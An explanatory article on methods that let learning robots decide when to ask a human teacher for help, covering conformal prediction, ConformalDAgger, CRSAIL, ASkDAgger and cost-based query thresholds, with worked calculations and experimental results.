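That last assumption failed in a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The plan was right in 87% of trials, above the 85% target, compared with 62% when the robot never asked. But the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

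The guarantee does not limit how often the robot asks, so a worse model gets the same coverage by asking more. The robot asked in 67% of the kitchen trials. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, in a test without the physical robot, the plan was still right 87% of the time, but the query rate rose to 86%.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate of the decisions the robot makes alone. In the kitchen, the plan was wrong in 13% of trials and the robot acted alone in 33%. If all the wrong plans occurred when the robot acted alone, 39% of its solo decisions were wrong, and the 85% target would still have been met.

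In a multi-step food-sorting test with a 75% target, the robot completed 74% of the tasks. It asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, treats KnowNo's rule as an advance on uncalibrated confidence thresholds but cautions that exchangeability is less plausible in sequential settings.

Later systems are designed to reach the same coverage with fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that fewer options remain. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared several ways of scoring the options with the same 85% target. When the model reasoned step by step before giving its confidence, the robot often ended up asking in nearly every case. It asked much less when the model first listed what the user might have meant and then scored the options under each meaning.

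The robot also checks whether it can do what the user wants. It simulates ten possible action sequences, describes the outcomes in words and adds the option "none of the above". If several options remain, it asks the person a question in words. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take the controls. In a task that involved putting a cup in a bin, people intervened in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger and 16% for EnsembleDAgger, which uses ensemble disagreement. These figures count each question in words as one step.

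### An interval that moves with the teacher's answers

KnowNo's cutoff stays fixed after calibration, so it can become wrong if the tasks or the teacher change. *Online* conformal prediction adjusts its range after each of the teacher's answers, so it can follow these changes without a separate calibration set.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapted this approach to a teacher who answers only some of the time. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts a margin on either side of each number in the robot's predicted action, such as its next position along an axis. If the teacher's action falls outside the interval, the margin grows. If it falls inside, the margin shrinks:

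new margin = old margin + (step size ÷ answer probability) × (miss − target miss rate)

Here "miss" is 1 if the teacher's action was outside the interval and 0 otherwise. If the teacher doesn't answer, the margin stays the same.

With a step size of 0.02, a target miss rate of 0.1 and an answer probability of 0.1, the updates are:

- after a miss, (0.02 ÷ 0.1) × (1 − 0.1) = +0.18
- after a hit, (0.02 ÷ 0.1) × (0 − 0.1) = −0.02

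One miss widens the margin as much as nine hits narrow it, so the margin holds steady when one answer in ten is a miss. If misses become more common than that, the margin grows until they become rarer.

Dividing by the answer probability compensates for the missing answers. If the teacher answers one decision in ten, each answer represents ten decisions. If the teacher answered every decision, the same miss would add only 0.018. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) traces this correction to inverse probability weighting, a standard statistical method for missing data.

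The query threshold applies to the overall size of the interval. The margins depend only on recent answers, so at any moment the interval is equally wide whether the robot is in a familiar place or a strange one. Its size therefore measures how wrong the robot has been recently. The robot can respond to a run of errors, but it cannot predict the first one, as it sometimes could with a novelty score.

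### Why the teacher has to volunteer some answers

A robot whose interval starts out narrow won't ask, and without answers the interval never changes. ConformalDAgger therefore relies on the teacher sometimes stepping in without being asked. If the teacher does this with probability *c* and the robot asks with probability *r*, the probability of an answer is *c* + *r* − *cr*.

In the main experiments, *c* was 0.2, so the teacher answers with probability 0.2 when the robot is sure not to ask and with probability 1 when it is sure to ask. With the step size above, a miss adds 0.09 to the margin if an unrequested answer reveals it and 0.018 if a query does. Unrequested answers therefore do the most to make the robot start asking.

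These volunteered answers came at random, not in response to mistakes. On the real robot, the interface prompted the person with 20% probability throughout each run. These spot checks could expose mistakes the robot made confidently, which any threshold on its own uncertainty would miss. However, the teacher answers about a fifth of the time even when nothing is wrong.

### A teacher who changes the goal

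In the first robot experiment, a simulated arm carried a cup to the place preferred by its teacher, which was a program. After ten demonstrations, the robot went through 15 episodes of two attempts each, retraining between episodes on the 300 most recent examples.

At the fifth episode, the teacher switched to a different goal. Until then, the teacher had intervened in about 20% of the steps, roughly the rate of volunteered answers. With ConformalDAgger, the intervention rate immediately rose to about 60%, compared with about 30% for EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the teacher's action at most 40% of the time, and the miss rate later settled at about 20%. EnsembleDAgger's miss rate, with an interval of three standard deviations, reached 100% and settled at about 40%.

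An ensemble is poor at detecting this kind of change because all its members learned from the old demonstrations. The robot is in familiar places, so the members agree, even though the actions they predict lead to the wrong goal. Comparing the robot's predictions with the teacher's new actions reveals the error immediately.

After retraining, ConformalDAgger's robot matched the new teacher more quickly than EnsembleDAgger's did, but it also had more new answers to learn from. The comparison shows that ConformalDAgger asked more when extra teaching was useful, but not that it learned more from each answer. LazyDAgger asked for even more help than ConformalDAgger after the switch.

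The advantage was specific to this kind of change. ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed about equally well when the teacher kept the same goal and when the robot's starting position changed. If the teacher volunteered answers in 90% of the steps, every method adapted quickly. But when the teacher had not changed, frequent answers produced many hits, which shrank the intervals too far, and in such short episodes the miss rate ended up above the target.

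### Wiping a whiteboard

Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard with a sponge. A person used a virtual-reality controller to give 50 demonstrations of wiping in a straight line. In one condition, the person then switched to a zigzag. The robot did the task 25 times before retraining, and each intervention lasted at least 16 time steps.

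While the person kept wiping in a straight line, the interval stayed below the query threshold, but above zero because the person's hand movements varied. When the person wiped in a zigzag, the interval crossed the threshold about halfway through an example run, and robot-requested help rose to about 35 time steps. EnsembleDAgger's requests increased only slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the original demonstrations varied little while the sponge was touching the board, which left EnsembleDAgger with little uncertainty there.

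Judging by the recorded paths, ConformalDAgger's robot drew a more distinct zigzag than EnsembleDAgger's after retraining, but the paper gives no success rate for this result. The comparison may also understate what an ensemble can do, because EnsembleDAgger used three samples from a single policy instead of several separately trained policies. The spread of such samples largely reflects how varied the demonstrations were.

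ConformalDAgger calculates its interval as if the teacher's action were correct, so it can't distinguish a change of strategy from clumsiness. A clumsy teacher would also widen the interval and trigger queries, so this score includes aleatoric uncertainty too. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies the related case in which the feedback itself is unreliable.

### Choosing the width at which to ask

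Calibration sets the width of the interval, but a person still has to choose the width at which the robot asks for help. Zhao and colleagues used thresholds of 0.06 in simulation and 0.07 on the real robot. They tuned the simulation threshold by hand so that the robot would ask some questions, but not too many, in the episodes before the teacher changed. That choice was therefore based on the teacher's workload, as in ThriftyDAgger, but without an explicit budget.

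The appendix reports results for other thresholds. At 0.03, both ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger asked for help 70–80% of the time in the first episode, even though the teacher had not changed. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger did not detect the new goal, while ConformalDAgger still adapted. Zhao and colleagues found ConformalDAgger's miss rate fairly stable for thresholds from 0.03 to 0.15. At 0.18 and above, the robot might not ask at all and would depend on answers the teacher volunteered.

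The threshold therefore affected the teacher's workload but had little effect on how well the robot learned. The tuning also relied on a period when the researchers knew that nothing had changed, which someone installing a robot in a new workplace may not have.

### What coverage leaves open

Coverage doesn't determine the query rate. If robots ask whenever their interval is wider than 0.07, a robot whose interval is always 0.05 wide never asks, while one whose interval is always 0.08 wide always asks, even though both intervals could contain the teacher's action 90% of the time.

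In Zhao and colleagues' tests on stock prices, the width of the intervals depended heavily on the step size. The method saw the true price only 10% of the time, and its target coverage was 90%. With a medium step size, the intervals for one forecasting model covered 90.3% of Amazon's prices and had an average width of 47. With a step size ten times larger, they covered 93.7% and averaged 425. If a robot's intervals varied this much, it could ask for help almost never or almost constantly, depending on the step size.

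Coverage also doesn't measure how often the robot makes errors. The teacher's action can fall outside a very narrow interval even when the robot's action would have worked just as well, and a wide interval can contain both the teacher's action and a robot action that knocks over the cup.

The guarantee also applies only to the long-run average. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this weaker than the guarantee for exchangeable data. However, it holds even if the data change abruptly. The proof for ConformalDAgger's update also averages over which answers arrive.

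For a constant step size, the proof limits the gap between the actual and target miss rates to

(*B* + step size ÷ answer probability) ÷ (step size × number of decisions),

where *B* is the largest possible error. With *B* = 1 and the numbers from the worked example, the limit is 60 divided by the number of decisions. An episode of the cup task had at most 200 steps, and the margins went back to their starting values after each one. Over 200 decisions, the limit is 30 percentage points, so a 10% target would allow a miss rate of up to 40%. Getting within one point takes 6,000 decisions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots typically run for a limited time, and they rely on the experiments to show that the method is useful in practice.

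Average coverage can also hide long runs of misses. In the stock-price tests, one model's intervals covered 90.2% of Amazon's prices overall, yet the longest run of consecutive misses averaged about 29. A robot could meet its coverage target and still do a lot of damage by going wrong for 29 steps in a row.

Later papers also study calibration with few answers. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) adds prior knowledge to the updates while keeping the long-run guarantee. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that anyone volunteers answers. Its learner either gives a list of possible answers or makes a query, and it gets no feedback on whether a list it gave was right.

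Skalse and colleagues control coverage and the query rate separately. The learner queries at random, at a rate that falls as the total number of decisions grows. For 8,000 decisions, the rate is 5%. At that length, with 32 possible settings for the size of the list, their guarantee still allows coverage to be 24 percentage points below the chosen level. They also prove that choosing queries by uncertainty, or by any other adaptive rule, can't improve on random queries in the worst case. Real data usually have structure that a better rule could use.

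The researchers tested the method on a monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into 14 categories, one safe and 13 risky. On prompts reworded to evade detection, the monitor's first choice was right only 59% of the time. With answers to about 5% of the prompts, the method could produce lists of possible categories that included the right one 72% of the time, but the lists contained an average of three categories. Someone must still decide what to do with a prompt when its list includes both "safe" and a risky category.

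### CRSAIL: a threshold set once on novelty

CRSAIL (Conformalized Rejection Sampling for Active Imitation Learning) uses a conformal quantile to set the query threshold directly. It measures how far the robot's current situation is from the fifth most similar one the expert has labelled. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann designed it to avoid asking the expert to label near-copies of existing examples, and describe it in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (December 2025).

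For calibration, the newly trained robot runs for a while without help, and the system records the distance for each situation it reaches. The user then chooses a query level. With 999 recorded situations and a level of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance, which leaves 49 situations above it. Calibration takes no work from the expert because the system can measure the distances without knowing the right answers.

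After each attempt, the expert labels the situations in which the robot's uncertainty exceeded the threshold. The expert never has to take over at short notice, but the queries can't prevent errors during the attempt and only help the robot learn afterward.

The chosen level would predict the query rate if the robot and its data stayed the same, but both change during training, and successive situations in a run are not independent. Firouzkouhi and colleagues therefore call the level a nominal query rate and the guarantee an idealized reference.

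They also decided not to recalibrate the threshold. When they recomputed it during training, the robot kept asking at about the same rate however much it had learned, which is also the objection to ThriftyDAgger's budget. With a fixed threshold, more situations count as familiar as the expert's labels accumulate, so the robot asks less and less often.

The tests used three simulated tasks, with trained programs as the experts. The table shows the percentage of training steps on which each method asked for a label; the original DAgger asks on every step.

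| Task | CRSAIL | ThriftyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Pushing an object to a target | 28.3% | 64.5% | 54.2% |
| Hopping on one leg | 36.7% | 27.6% | 86.2% |

CRSAIL made 65% fewer queries than the next best method on the pendulum and 48% fewer on the pushing task. It reached the expert's level in every run of both tasks. On the hopping task, it made a third more queries than ThriftyDAgger. The expert in that task often fell over after a few hops, so a situation could be close to the expert's examples and still lead to a fall.

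These results used levels of 93% for the first two tasks and 95% for hopping, far above the query rates in the table. Firouzkouhi and colleagues also varied the level on the pushing task. Here are the averages over five sizes of starting dataset, with five runs for each.

| Chosen level | Actual query rate | Runs that reached the expert's level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 16 of 25 |
| 70% | 15% | 24 of 25 |
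| 80% | 16% | 19 of 25 |
| 90% | 23% | 24 of 25 |
| 93% | 28% | 25 of 25 |
| 95% | 35% | 25 of 25 |
| 99% | 61% | 25 of 25 |

A higher level led to more queries, so users can raise or lower the query rate by changing it, but a user who chose 50% to get a 50% query rate would have got 8%. The rate also depends on how long training lasts. At the 93% level, the robot matched the expert after an average of 219 queries and then made another 346 before training ended. At 99%, the figures were 329 and 894.

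Firouzkouhi and colleagues call the method robust to the choice of level. Success was reliable from about 91% upwards, but the number of queries more than doubled between 91% and 99%. They found the best range by trying several levels, so users may still have to tune the level themselves.

After the switch to a zigzag on the whiteboard, the sponge would still pass close to many places that the straight-line demonstrations covered. CRSAIL would treat those places as familiar and request no new labels there, so the robot would keep wiping in a straight line. ConformalDAgger would detect the change, but only because the person sometimes provides labels without being asked.

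## ASkDAgger (2025): a threshold that tracks the share of failures caught

ConformalDAgger detects a robot's confident mistakes only when a person volunteers an answer. ASkDAgger's learner asks about its uncertain decisions and a random share of the others, then uses the answers to set the threshold. The user sets a target, such as asking about 90% of the decisions the learner would get wrong, and the threshold adjusts to keep to that target as the learner retrains. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) tested ASkDAgger on handwritten digits, simulated robot tasks and two real robots.

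### The learner shows its plan

When a learner in the DAgger family asks for help, it usually hands over control without revealing what it would have done. In ASkDAgger, the learner first shows the teacher its planned action, for example by marking on a camera image where the robot will pick up an object and where it will put it down. If the teacher approves the plan, the robot carries it out and stores it as a demonstration. Otherwise, the teacher demonstrates the right action.

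The teacher can also relabel a rejected plan that would have been right for another command. If the command was to pack an alarm clock and the robot planned to pick up a toy dinosaur, the plan becomes a demonstration of how to pack the dinosaur.

Each approval or rejection shows whether the learner would have failed at that level of uncertainty. With enough records, the algorithm can estimate how many failures a threshold would catch and how many needless queries it would cause. The user can set a target for sensitivity, specificity, or the success rate of the learner and teacher together. By contrast, the fixed query budget of Hoque and colleagues does not depend on how often the learner is wrong.

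### Why some queries have to be random

To estimate sensitivity, the algorithm needs to know how many failures the learner did not ask about, but a learner that asks only when it is unsure gets no feedback on those cases. Suppose it asks only when its uncertainty score is above 0.50, and the teacher rejects 11 of its plans. All 11 known failures are above the threshold, so the sensitivity appears to be 100%, however many mistakes the learner made below it.

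With a target of 90%, an estimate of 100% would suggest that the learner was being more cautious than the user wanted, so the algorithm would raise the threshold. The learner would then stop getting answers about the newly excluded cases, the estimate would return to 100%, and the threshold would rise again.

*PARTNR* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the method, had the teacher watch the robot act and correct mistakes the robot had not asked about. Each correction counted as a missed error, and each action the teacher left alone counted as a success. The threshold then moved in proportion to the difference between the desired and estimated sensitivity. This works only if the teacher watches all the time, as in HG-DAgger.

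ASkDAgger asks at random instead, with a fixed probability *r* on every decision, whatever the uncertainty score. These random queries also catch some failures, so the threshold doesn't have to catch as many. Let *s* be the share of failures that the threshold catches on its own. The remaining share is 1 − *s*, and the random queries catch a fraction *r* of it, so

total sensitivity = *s* + *r*(1 − *s*).

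With a target of 0.9 and *r* = 0.2, this gives 0.9 = *s* + 0.2 − 0.2*s*, so 0.8*s* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.875. Out of 1,000 failures, the threshold catches 875 and the random queries catch 25 of the other 125. If the threshold were set to catch 900 by itself, the random queries would raise the total to 920, and the teacher would answer more queries than the target requires.

The success rate follows the same formula, with *s* as the success rate that the threshold would achieve without random queries. Random queries lower specificity, because they also fall on decisions the learner would get right. If the threshold alone would let a share *t* of correct decisions through without a query, random queries reduce specificity to *t*(1 − *r*).

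Random queries therefore limit the targets a user can choose. Sensitivity can't be lower than *r*, and specificity can't be higher than 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.2, for example, a user can't choose a specificity of 90%, because random queries already interrupt 20% of the learner's correct decisions.

### How the threshold moves

The algorithm recomputes the threshold at every decision, in five steps.

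1. It takes a window of recent decisions. For a sensitivity target, the window extends back until it contains a minimum number of plans that the teacher rejected, which was 15 in the simulated robot tests. For a specificity target it needs approved plans instead, and for a success target either kind counts.
2. It corrects old scores for drift, since the learner usually becomes less uncertain as it retrains. The algorithm fits a straight line to the scores over time and shifts each old score along it. If scores have fallen by an average of 0.01 per update, a score of 0.50 from ten updates ago becomes 0.40.
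3. It fits a logistic curve to the answered cases. This S-shaped curve gives the probability of failure at each level of uncertainty. For instance, it might give 5% at a score of 0.3, 50% at 0.6 and 95% at 0.9.
4. It fills in the missing labels. For each decision that the learner made alone, it reads the failure probability off the curve and draws a label at random with that probability. It then finds the threshold that would meet the target on the real and drawn labels together.
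5. It repeats the draw several times and uses the median of the resulting thresholds, so that one unlucky draw has little effect.

In this invented example, the target is 0.9, *r* is 0.2, the window contains 120 decisions, and the current threshold is 0.50.

| Decisions in the window | Number | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.50, all answered | 20 | 11 rejected plans |
| Below 0.50, answered because of a random query | 20 | 1 rejected plan |
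| Below 0.50, never asked about | 80 | about 4 drawn from the curve |

If the algorithm used only the teacher's answers, it would count 12 failures, 11 of them above the threshold. That is 92%, more than the 87.5% the threshold needs to catch, so the algorithm would raise it. With the drawn labels, the algorithm counts 16 failures, and the same 11 are only 69% of them. Catching 87.5% means catching 14, so the algorithm lowers the threshold until three more failures are above it.

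The learner asks about every case above the threshold but only a random fifth of those below it, so low-uncertainty cases are underrepresented in the answers. The drawn labels correct for that imbalance. But without the random queries, there would be no answers at low uncertainty, and the lower end of the curve would be a guess.

### Sixty thousand handwritten digits

Luijkx and colleagues checked the threshold on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. At each of 468 steps, the learner classified 128 new images. It received an image's correct label when its uncertainty was above the threshold, or at random with 10% probability. It retrained every five steps. To score uncertainty, the researchers ran the network 16 times with different parts switched off at random, averaged the probabilities, and subtracted the highest average from one.

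ASkDAgger tested nine targets, from 0.1 to 0.9, for each of sensitivity, specificity and success rate, and repeated every run ten times. The threshold kept sensitivity and specificity close to the target at all nine values. The paper also tested the sensitivity version without the drawn labels and without the drift correction. The table shows averages over all of training for six of the targets. The last column is calculated from the paper's reported sensitivity and overall accuracy.

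| Target sensitivity | Full method | Without drawn labels | Without drift correction | Correct decisions on which the full method asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.104 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.304 | 0.171 | 0.272 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.236 | 0.448 | 19% |
| 0.7 | 0.695 | 0.350 | 0.655 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 0.793 | 0.447 | 0.764 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.628 | 0.880 | 45% |

Accounting for the missing labels matters far more than correcting for drift. Without the drawn labels, a user who asked the system to catch 90% of failures would have had 63% caught. The drift correction matters mainly early in training, when uncertainty falls fast and a threshold based on old scores is too high.

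A high target adds many more needless queries per extra failure caught than a low one. Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.3 catches another 20% of failures and adds needless queries on 3% of correct decisions. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 catches another 10% of failures and adds needless queries on 12% of correct decisions, because the last failures have uncertainty scores similar to those of many correct decisions.

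Random queries add to the teacher's workload. With a target sensitivity of 0.5, the learner queried the teacher on 14% of its correct decisions when *r* was 0.05 and 26% when *r* was 0.2. With a target of 0.9, the figures were 44% and 50%, a smaller difference because the threshold already triggered so many queries. Sensitivity stayed on target at all three tested values of *r*, except when *r* was 0.2 and the target was 0.1. In that case it was 0.2, the lowest value the formula allows.

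The loose thresholds did surprisingly little harm to learning, and the learner eventually learned to read the digits in all three modes. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and the random queries supply a lot of labels. With a target of 0.1 and *r* = 0.1, random queries alone meet the target, so every query is random, yet the learner still receives about 6,000 labelled images. This experiment therefore can't show that a loose threshold would be harmless for a robot whose teacher gives only a few hundred answers.

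### Three targets as the learner improves

The three kinds of target can give the teacher similar workloads at first but very different ones as the learner improves. The next table applies the trade-off measured on MNIST to 1,000 decisions by a learner that errs on 20% of them at first and on 2% later. It assumes that *r* is 0.1 and that the scores separate errors from correct decisions equally well at both stages.

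| Target | Queries at 20% errors | Missed errors at 20% errors | Queries at 2% errors | Missed errors at 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 90% | 540 | 20 | 459 | 2 |
| Specificity of 81% | 252 | 100 | 196 | 10 |
| Success rate of 95% | 390 | 50 | 100 | 18 |

With the sensitivity target, the learner makes a tenth as many mistakes by the end, but the teacher still answers 85% as many queries, and only about one query in 25 catches an error. A fixed query budget has the same weakness, but with the sensitivity target the query rate can fall if training makes the scores better at separating errors from correct decisions.

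The specificity target limits the teacher's workload from the start, but it allows many errors while the learner still performs poorly. Those errors become rarer only because the learner improves.

Only the success target responds directly to how good the learner is. At first it requires a sensitivity of 75%, because 50 of the 200 errors can be missed. Once the learner alone succeeds more than 95% of the time, the algorithm stops making queries based on uncertainty and makes only the random ones. Luijkx and colleagues saw this pattern on MNIST, where the query rate fell as the learner improved and reached its minimum when the learner's own success rate passed the target.

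The drawback is that the learner no longer chooses its queries to catch the remaining errors. In the example, it misses 18 of the last 20, compared with 2 under the sensitivity target. It also has less chance to improve, because 100 random queries reveal only about two errors.

ASkDAgger recommends a high sensitivity target when failures are a serious problem and a specificity target when needless queries are. But under the first section's rule for weighing errors against queries, even serious failures don't justify keeping the same sensitivity as the error rate falls. At a 20% error rate, the sensitivity target leads to 150 more queries than the success target and prevents 30 more errors. If an error wastes 20 minutes and a query takes 1, those extra queries save much more time than they take. At a 2% error rate, the sensitivity target leads to 359 more queries and prevents 16 more errors,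 or about 22 queries per error, so the extra queries take slightly more time than they save. A user with a fixed sensitivity target would have to lower it by hand somewhere between these two error rates.

### Teaching a simulated arm to pack and sort

The main robot experiments used CLIPort, a model that uses a camera image and a written command to choose where to pick up an object and where to put it. It learned four simulated tasks, such as packing named objects in a box and putting blocks of a given colour in bowls. The sensitivity target was 0.9, with *r* = 0.2. Luijkx and colleagues trained ten models for each task and method, each with 300 interactive demonstrations.

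The threshold kept sensitivity, measured over the latest 50 failures, near 0.9 on all four tasks. ASkDAgger's models did at least as well as models trained with SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, and clearly better on commands about objects, shapes or colours absent from the training commands. They needed far fewer demonstrations from the teacher, because many of their training examples were approved or relabelled plans.

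Little of this advantage seems to come from the threshold. One of the rival methods used ASkDAgger's threshold but discarded the learner's plans, and it also did worse on the new objects and needed more demonstrations. Relabelling explains most of the gain on new objects. Some of the "unseen" objects appeared in the training scenes as distractions, so when the robot reached for one by mistake, relabelling could turn the attempt into a training example for that object. ASkDAgger's average score on the four unseen tasks was 62% higher than that of a version without relabelling but otherwise identical.

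The comparison also depends on how much effort an approval takes. If it takes almost none, ASkDAgger is clearly ahead. If it takes as much as a demonstration, all the methods learn about equally well for the same teaching effort, except that ASkDAgger still leads on unseen objects. If relabelling takes that much effort too, ASkDAgger requires more teaching effort than the others on familiar objects.

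The rival methods were also modified. ThriftyDAgger and SafeDAgger normally train separate networks, but these versions used the values that CLIPort gave to each location. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the threshold holds its target on robot tasks, but weak evidence that it produces better queries than other thresholds.

### Learning from confident failures

ASkDAgger also uses the answers to decide which examples to train on most. Recent failures at low uncertainty get the highest priority because they are confident mistakes, and recent successes at low uncertainty get the lowest. With the settings from the simulated tasks, the learner is about 22 times as likely to pick a new failure with an uncertainty of 0.2 as a new success with the same uncertainty. Frequently chosen examples get less weight each time they are used in training, to avoid distorting the result.

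To test this, the researchers switched learners from familiar shapes to new shapes and then to household objects, with 150 demonstrations at each stage. Prioritizing examples made little difference on the first task. After the second, larger switch, learners that prioritized examples succeeded more often than those that chose them evenly.

This part of the method also depends on random queries. A failure with a score far below the threshold can enter the training data only if the learner asks about it at random. With *r* = 0.2, four out of five such failures go unrecorded.

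### Bolts in an engine

A real robot arm had to insert coloured bolts into a 3D-printed model of a diesel engine. Each command named one of four colours and one of seven holes. The operator saw the robot's plan on a screen and could approve it, relabel it or click on the right locations. Over 150 demonstrations, sensitivity followed its target, and the robot and operator together kept a high success rate while the robot was still learning. Late in training, most of the new demonstrations were approvals.

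The researchers timed each kind of answer from a 45-minute video of one run.

| Answer | Operator's time | Time for the whole cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | 3.7 seconds | about 37 seconds |
| Demonstrate the right action | 7.0 seconds | about 40 seconds |
| Relabel a rejected plan | 7.5 seconds | about 8 seconds |

A needless query therefore took the operator about half as long as one that caught a failure. This saved the whole system only about 3 seconds in 40, because the robot needed about 25 seconds to carry out any action. Relabelling takes little time by comparison, since the robot doesn't have to carry out the relabelled plan.

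These timings don't include the time someone busy elsewhere would need to switch tasks. If that person took 30 seconds to turn to the screen and understand the situation, an approval would take 33.7 seconds and a demonstration 37, so a needless query would take almost as long as a useful one. The researchers say studies with participants are still needed to measure mental load.

They also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, which sorted objects into bins for paper and organic waste. This was meant to show that the method works with a robot's built-in skills, and the paper gives no measurements for it. The researchers did not test the specificity and success targets on any robot, so the evidence for those targets comes only from MNIST.

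### When failures become rare

The algorithm needs labelled failures to measure sensitivity, and a good learner produces few. If the learner errs on 20% of decisions and queries 90% of its errors, the algorithm finds 15 labelled failures in about 83 decisions. At an error rate of 2%, it needs about 833. The simulated robots retrained after every episode that produced a demonstration, so many of those decisions would come from older versions of the learner. The drift correction can shift the old scores, but it assumes that they changed linearly and that the scores of failures and successes moved together.

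Fifteen failures also give only a rough estimate of the share a threshold catches. If the true share is 90%, the share caught in a sample of 15 will typically be off by about 8 percentage points.

Confident failures are rarer still. Suppose the learner errs on 20 decisions in 1,000 and the threshold catches 87.5% of these errors. That leaves 2.5 errors per 1,000 decisions, and with *r* = 0.2 the random queries find about one every 2,000 decisions. Most windows of 15 failures would then contain no confident failure, so the algorithm's estimate of the failures it misses would come almost entirely from the shape of the curve.

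Li and colleagues' progress estimate doesn't need frequent recalibration, because it doesn't change when the robot retrains. In simulated tests, they had to run the robot 50 more times after each round of training to recalibrate or retrain three rival methods. They left those methods out of their real-robot tests because calibration from 20 runs was "highly unstable". Their method used the same settings in every round of all eight tasks. In one task, taking a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket, the robot's success rate rose from 75% to 90% in two rounds, compared with 80% for ThriftyDAgger.

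ASkDAgger needs no extra runs because it calibrates on answers the teacher gives anyway. However, Li and colleagues' experience suggests that users should be wary of any threshold based on a few dozen recent cases.

### What the curve assumes

A logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so in practice its estimate of the probability of failure keeps dropping as uncertainty falls to zero. Luijkx and colleagues point out that this shape is right for several common distributions of scores. For bell-shaped distributions, it is exact only if the scores of failures and successes are equally spread out. If the scores of failures are more spread out, some failures will have very low scores, and the true probability of failure will rise again as uncertainty nears zero.

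In the 120-decision example, the curve implied about four failures among the 80 decisions the learner never asked about. A real failure rate of 15% would make it 12. If the extra eight all had very low scores, the new threshold would catch 14 of 24 failures, or 58%, while the algorithm would report 14 of 16, or 87.5%.

The random queries should eventually reveal this, since the teacher would reject about 3 in 20 of those plans instead of 1 in 20. But with only 20 random answers, there is an 18% chance of seeing at most one rejection. A user who cares about confident failures could check the rejection rate among random queries separately, because it measures the missed errors without relying on a curve.

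The method can meet its sensitivity target even if the uncertainty score is unrelated to failure. To reach 90% sensitivity, it would then make the learner ask about 90% of all decisions. This is safer than a hand-set threshold, which would miss the errors without any sign of trouble, but it gives the teacher more work. A query rate that stays near the sensitivity target is a sign that the score needs replacing.

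### Teachers who approve bad plans

The algorithm treats every approval as proof that the plan would have worked, but human teachers sometimes approve bad plans. In the simulated tasks the assumption held because the "teacher" was a program that tried each plan, checked whether it succeeded and then reset the scene.

Suppose a teacher overlooks one bad plan in ten, regardless of the uncertainty score. Recorded failures then fall by 10% both above and below the threshold, so neither the estimated sensitivity nor the threshold changes. The robot queries the teacher on 90% of the plans that would fail, but the teacher stops only 90% of those, so 81% of failures are prevented. The robot also stores the approved mistakes as demonstrations. *Physical AI* makes the general point that adding corrections to the training data helps only when they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

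The teacher's mistakes affect the success target more directly, since its formula assumes that the teacher's action always works. In the earlier example, 390 queries kept the failure rate at 5%. If one answer in ten led to a failure, those queries would add 39 failures, and the real success rate would be about 91%. Luijkx and colleagues leave imperfect teachers to future work.

### Decisions slow enough to show

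The teacher can judge a plan only if the robot can show it before acting. This is easy when one decision covers a whole action, such as moving a bolt from a holder to a hole. It isn't practical for steering a car, because the learner may choose a new action many times a second and a 3.7-second approval would come too late. Luijkx and colleagues therefore recommend the method for choosing and aiming skills the robot already has. For fast control, they suggest slowing the robot down when it asks, or combining the threshold with a person who can take over.

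## Two robot studies of 2026: asking only when the answer is worth its cost

ASkDAgger's sensitivity target controls what share of failures the learner asks about, but not whether each answer is worth the interruption. Two studies from late 2026 compare the likely benefit of a question with its cost. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (September 2026), Pathak and Krishna calculate a threshold from a robot's measured accuracy and the cost of a question. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (November 2026), Jiang and colleagues train a robot on records of past missions to recognize when a person's help would get it moving again.

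### From the price of a question to a threshold

In Pathak and Krishna's study, a robot that has just failed at a task can either carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first ask the teacher one question. The unit of penalty is one retry. The right repair counts as 1 and a question as 3. A wrong repair adds 10, for a total of 11, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start over. The teacher is a program that names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

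Let *p* be the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right, and *c* the cost of a question. The expected costs are:

- acting: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 11 = 11 − 10*p*
- asking: *c* + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10*p*) + 0.05 × 11 = *c* + 3 − 1.5*p*

After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis, which is why *p* also appears in the cost of asking. Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even point:

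*p* = (8 − *c*) ÷ 8.5.

The table shows how the threshold changes with the penalty for asking a question, and the penalty each of the two choices carries for a robot that is right 40% of the time.

| Cost of a question | Ask if *p* is below | Cost of acting at *p* = 0.40 | Cost of asking at *p* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
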